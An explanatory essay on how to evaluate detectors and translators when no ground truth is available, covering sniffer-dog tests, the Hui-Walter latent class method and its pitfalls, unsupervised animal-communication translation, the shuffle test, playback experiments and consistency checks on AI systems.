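| Colour and TNT | 4 | Can pass |
| Colour only | 2 | Can pass |
| TNT only | 2 | Must fail |
| Neither | 1 | Must fail |

A detector that perceives only TNT can't tell the empty blue box from the empty yellow one. It must pick the same match for both, and the judge will see that one match is the wrong colour. The judge can therefore expose any detector that misses a distinction the judge can see. But a detector that sees only colour and one that also smells TNT can make the same choices, so the judge can't tell which one smells TNT.

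Let P(x) be what the detector perceives given input x. Its reply depends only on P(x), so if P(x) = P(y), it must give x and y the same reply. It therefore fails on at least one of them if no single reply is acceptable for both. A detector that draws every distinction the judge draws avoids this problem, because it can ignore any further distinctions. Mahran proves that such a detector can pass every test the judge can grade by perception alone, provided that each input has an acceptable reply. Passing therefore sets a minimum on what a detector can distinguish, but no maximum.

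The proof assumes that the detector remembers nothing from earlier trials and always gives the same reply to the same input. It also assumes sharp boundaries between classes, whereas a real dog may notice a faint odour on one pass and miss it on the next. The judge must present both members of any pair that the detector confuses, but a short test may not include both. If the detector replies at random, it has at most a one in four chance of getting both members of a confused pair right. If each member is presented five times, the chance of getting all ten replies right is at most one in 1,024.

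A failed test shows an inability to make the distinction only if the detector was trying to pass, since a dog that can make the distinction may still choose badly when tired. Passing does not prove competence either, because a photocopier could match X-rays perfectly without detecting any disease.

### How an answer key gets around the limit

Suppose the colleague who loaded the boxes numbered them and wrote down which ones contain TNT. The judge still can't smell anything, but can look up the answer for each box by its number. The correct reply is now "TNT" for two boxes and "empty" for the other two. A detector that can't distinguish the loaded blue box from the empty blue one must give the same reply to both, so it gets one of them wrong. So if a detector is right about all four boxes, trial after trial, it can tell the loaded ones from the empty ones.

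This part of Mahran's proof doesn't require the judge to perceive the difference. The acceptable replies can come from anyone, and the colleague who placed the TNT knows where it is, so people who can't smell TNT can certify that a dog can.

The proof shows that the detector distinguishes the boxes, but not which property it uses, so evaluators still need matched blanks. The key also can't test for distinctions that nobody recorded. For example, if nobody recorded the TNT's age, a dog that could smell how old it was would get the same score as one that couldn't.

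### What agreement between two detectors can prove

Nobody can label where a natural signal occurs without some way to find it. But if two detectors keep agreeing, they may both be perceiving the signal. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) showed that under certain conditions the accuracy of two tests can be calculated from their agreement, even if nobody knows which patients are ill.

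Their method applies two tests to everyone in two populations. Each person has one of four combinations of results. Since the counts for the four combinations add up to the number of people tested, each population supplies three independent numbers, which makes six in all. There are also six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test, and the prevalence in each population.

According to *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, the method assumes that prevalence differs between the populations and that each test is equally accurate in both. It also assumes that the tests' errors are independent given the true state. Among ill people, for example, a miss by one test must not make a miss by the other more likely.

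Suppose that a dog and an electronic nose each test 1,000 patients at two clinics.

| Result | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Both alert | 365 | 81 |
| Only the dog alerts | 135 | 99 |
| Only the nose alerts | 85 | 89 |
| Neither alerts | 415 | 731 |

The evaluator can work out the accuracy of both in four steps:

1. Compare the clinics. The dog alerts to 50% of patients at A and 18% at B, a difference of 0.32. The nose alerts to 45% and 17%, a difference of 0.28.
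2. Find how often the two alert together beyond chance. If their alerts were unrelated, both would alert to 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5% of patients at A. The actual figure is 36.5%, an excess of 0.14. At B, the excess is 0.081 − 0.18 × 0.17 = 0.0504.
3. Attribute the excess to the disease, since independent errors can't produce it. Let *a* and *b* be the prevalence at A and B. Let D be the dog's alert rate among ill people minus its rate among healthy people, and let N be the same difference for the nose. Then:

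   (*a* − *b*)D = 0.32 and (*a* − *b*)N = 0.28

   *a*(1 − *a*)DN = 0.14 and *b*(1 − *b*)DN = 0.0504

The solution is *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.1, D = 0.8 and N = 0.7.
4. Half the patients at A are ill, and the dog alerts to 50% of all patients there. Its alert rates for ill and healthy people differ by 80 points, so it must alert to 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. By the same reasoning, the nose alerts to 80% and 10%.

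The equations also have a mirror-image solution, in which 90% of patients at B are ill and both detectors alert mostly to healthy people. To exclude it, the evaluator must assume that at least one detector is better than guessing. If the clinics had the same prevalence, both differences in the first step would be zero, and the equations would have no unique solution.

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from 555 people in an American school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had the disease, and that the tests' sensitivities were 96.6% and 96.9%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the sensitivities were 97.0% and 96.7%.

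The agreement is close, but the check is weaker than it looks because the 362 patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data and were probably among the 1,322. People known to be ill also can't be used to check specificity. Hui and Walter write that independence is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their own example used two skin tests that both rely on a hardened patch on the arm.

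### When both detectors use the same cue

Suppose that the dog and the nose can't smell the disease, but both respond to tobacco. Half the patients at A smoke, and a tenth of those at B do. The dog alerts to 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, and the nose to 80% and 10%. The expected counts are the same as those in the table, so the method gives the same answers as before, and the evaluator concludes that the dog detects 90% of cases of the disease. If the disease is equally common among smokers and non-smokers, the dog's alerts carry no information about it. At clinic A, the dog alerts to half of the ill patients and half of the healthy ones.

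The calculation correctly finds two hidden groups and measures how well the detectors separate them, but the counts don't identify those groups as ill and healthy. Spencer's *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers* discusses the same problem in models that estimate how often juries reach the right verdict, where researchers have to treat a hidden group as the truth.

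Detectors that do perceive the disease can also share errors. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons, which are that tests often measure the same substance and that all may work less well on mild cases. If two detectors find every advanced tumour and no early ones, the method counts patients with early tumours as healthy and gives both detectors a sensitivity of 100%. *Large-scale evaluation of bacteriological-based method and qPCR performance* used the Hui–Walter method to compare bacterial culture with a DNA test for brucellosis in livestock. Those tests work quite differently, but if both use the same tissue, both will miss an infection confined to another organ.

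*Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* notes that errors that tend to occur together generally make both sensitivity and specificity look too high. That study compared ways of reading a gene and found no convincing sign of shared errors in its own data, so assuming that errors are independent can be reasonable. But *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when that assumption fails.

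The data may not reveal the failure. With two tests and two populations, all six numbers go into estimating the six unknowns, which leaves none to check the assumption. More tests would provide spare data, but Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues found in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* that the usual statistical checks have trouble detecting shared errors. A small sample with a reliable diagnosis would help more. In the tobacco example, it would quickly show that the dog alerts to ill and healthy people equally often.

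With three tests, one population is enough to estimate the error rates, because there are seven independent counts and seven unknowns. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, applied this to three readers who looked for thickened lung linings on X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills. By their estimates, one reader missed 36% of cases, while the other two missed 24% and 25%. The first reader may have been less accurate or used different criteria, but Walter and Irwig note that the results also fit the possibility that the other two shared errors.

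This is a serious problem for a detector that perceives more than its rivals. If two detectors respond to tobacco and a third responds to the disease, the method will rate the third as the worst. For the same reason, agreement between AI classifiers trained on the same data is weak evidence. For example, a second network trained on the COVID-19 X-rays that DeGrave's team used could easily have made the same mistakes as the first.

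### Why repeatability is not accuracy

Testing the same detector twice is the extreme case of shared errors, because whatever caused an error the first time is likely to cause it again.

Repeatability limits how accurate a detector can be, because when two yes-or-no verdicts on the same sample differ, one must be wrong. In the breath study by Half and colleagues, the dogs gave matching verdicts on 95.1% of the samples they tested twice. One of the two verdicts on each of the other samples was wrong, so at least about 2.5% of all verdicts on the repeat-tested samples were wrong. The matching verdicts could all have been right or all wrong.

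Comparing simple measures of agreement between populations can also mislead. Kappa, a common measure, is 0 when two detectors agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Walter and Irwig point out that kappa tends to fall when a condition is very rare or very common, even if the detectors' error rates stay the same. In the example above, the dog and the nose have a kappa of 0.56 at clinic A and 0.35 at clinic B, although each is equally accurate at both clinics.

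### Translating animals without a dictionary

Animal communication is an especially hard case. Nobody is fluent in sperm whale communication, so an evaluator has no reference translation to compare with a machine's. There may not even be a second translator whose errors are unrelated to the first one's.

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) asked when a machine could learn to translate without seeing any message paired with its translation. They illustrate this with three Welsh sentences: "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd siarc eog" and "bwytaodd eog bennog". Suppose a reader knows no Welsh but knows that the sentences describe which sea creatures eat which, and that sharks eat sharks and salmon, while salmon eat herring. "Bwytaodd" is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" is the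 only word that appears twice in one sentence, and only sharks eat their own kind, so it should mean "shark". "Eog" must then mean "salmon", and "bennog" must mean "herring".

To translate a whole language, the researcher would run a large set of candidate translators on many messages. A language model, prompted with a description of the animals, would estimate how plausible each translation is, and the researcher would keep the translator whose output was most plausible overall. This can work because wrong translations are sometimes nonsense, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow".

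Suppose that each wrong translation has a 10% chance of being nonsense. A translator that gets every message wrong has a 0.9^200 chance of producing no nonsense in 200 messages, or about seven in ten billion. Even among a million such translators, there is less than a one in 1,000 chance that any would survive. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a more general bound for this kind of model:

error ≤ constant × ln(number of candidate translators) / (share of nonsense × number of messages)

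The number of messages here can't exceed the number of different messages in the language. A rich language is therefore easier to translate than a simple one, because it gives more chances to detect that a translator is wrong.

A second model uses relations between concepts such as sharks and salmon. Its error bound includes a term that does not shrink as researchers collect more recordings. This term is smaller when each concept has more relations to others, and larger when the animals' world overlaps less with what the language model has learned. Halving that overlap makes the term four times as large.

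These results concern what is possible in principle, and Goldwasser and colleagues tested them only on randomly generated artificial languages. The results assume that the candidates include the correct translator and that the language model would not rate its output as nonsense. A model trained on human writing might rate a true remark about echolocation that way. The theory also doesn't show whether a particular translator of real whale calls is accurate.

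### The shuffle test

*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a way to test a translator without ground truth. The evaluator divides a recorded conversation into turns, and the translator translates each turn without access to the others. A language model then compares the translated turns in their original order with the same turns in a random order, and picks the more coherent version. A translator whose output is unrelated to the source should win about half of these comparisons. If the original order wins more often, the translations must contain some information about the conversation.

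Translating the turns separately matters because a model that receives a whole text can invent a coherent story. When Paradise and colleagues had GPT-3.5 translate a complete article in Santali, an Indian language, it turned an account of a railway line in Patna into an essay about wild animals. Scores based on how good the English looks don't reliably catch such inventions. GPT-4o-mini scored higher than GPT-5 on this measure, although many of GPT-4o-mini's translations scored 0 out of 100 when the researchers compared them with the English version of the article.

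The researchers checked whether the shuffle test tracks real accuracy by having 15 language models translate human languages that have little training data. They took ten Wikipedia articles in each of ten languages and split them into paragraphs. GPT-5 judged the paragraph order, and GPT-4 compared the translations with English versions. The researchers also had GPT-5 create ten languages for imaginary aliens. The table gives the correlation between the shuffle score and the comparison with English versions.

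| What the researchers compared | Wikipedia | Artificial languages |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores of different translators | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Average scores of different languages | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The test is therefore good at ranking translators and languages by their averages. It is much less reliable for a single article, where the correlation was 0.54. Some of the noise probably comes from the English articles, which are not exact translations.

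The artificial languages are a weaker stand-in for whale calls than they seem. GPT-5 invented the languages, wrote the texts and their English versions, and judged the order of the translations. The translators also received a long description of each language, and no such description exists for whale calls.

A perfect translator can fail the shuffle test if the order of the messages doesn't matter. Paradise and colleagues imagine cows that mostly repeat "I'm here. Where are you?", messages that make equal sense in almost any order.

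A bad translator can also pass the test. Paradise and colleagues describe a text in which each segment begins with a higher number than the last, so a translator could get a perfect score by translating only the numbers. They argue that anyone who read the output would notice. A more fluent invention would be harder to spot. If whales start a conversation with one kind of call and end it with another, a translator could turn the first into a greeting and the second into a farewell, and invent everything in between. The English would usually make more sense in its original order than shuffled, and nothing in it would look wrong.

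The recording could supply a similar cue. If the calls grow fainter as the whales swim away, a translator could use loudness to decide how far its story has progressed. Evaluators could check for this by giving the translator only the background noise between calls. If that output also passed the shuffle test, passing would not be evidence that the translator understood the calls.

### What playback adds

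A playback experiment, in which researchers play a sound to animals and watch what they do, tests a translation against something other than its own coherence. If a translator renders a call as a warning about killer whales, playing the call should make whales respond as they do to killer whales. Paradise and colleagues cite an experiment in which male sperm whales that heard killer-whale sounds broke off their dives and gathered together. An invented translation would probably fail this test by predicting the wrong response, provided that the people recording the behaviour don't know which call the whales heard.

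Playback can't check everything. A warning should change what whales do, but a remark about how long ago they last surfaced may not. Playback can also harm animals. In one study that Paradise and colleagues cite, song sparrows that repeatedly heard predators raised 40% fewer young.

Paradise and colleagues argue that recordings alone may be good enough at this early stage. In their model, a researcher who uses only recordings spends a quarter as much as one who runs many playback experiments. If a recording costs 1/2,400 as much as an experiment, the recordings-only translator's average error is at most about 0.05 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model measures error by whatever score the researcher chooses. If an invented story can do well on the shuffle test, a researcher who relies on that score may collect more recordings and only find a more convincing story. Paradise and colleagues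 acknowledge that experiments could be particularly useful for fine distinctions and unfamiliar situations.

### Consistency checks

Even if nobody can grade an answer, people can sometimes see that two answers can't both be right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses this to test AI systems on questions whose answers humans don't know. Someone who can't predict the football World Cup still knows that Argentina's chance of winning it can't be higher than its chance of getting through the group stage.

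Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or flipping the board can't change who is winning. The researchers compared the engine's ratings of 200,000 such positions before and after rotating or flipping them, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The ratings differed by more than 0.05 for 20% of the positions, and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. A search designed to find failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling. Giving the engine eight times as much computation per position reduced the failures by a factor of only three to seven.

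The researchers found plainer mistakes in language models that are now several generations old. GPT-4 sometimes forecast a worse sports record for a later year than for an earlier one, although a record can only improve. GPT-3.5 sometimes denied a defendant bail but granted it after the researchers added another crime to the defendant's record.

Evaluators can use the same approach on detectors. When DeGrave's team swapped the letters on two chest X-rays, the network's estimates of the patients' odds of having COVID-19 changed enormously, though the patients had not changed. The team could therefore tell that the network was making errors without knowing who was infected.

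A failed check shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one, and passing doesn't show that either answer is right. For example, a forecaster that gave every event a 50% chance would pass the World Cup check, and an engine that rated every chess position a draw would pass every test of rotated boards.
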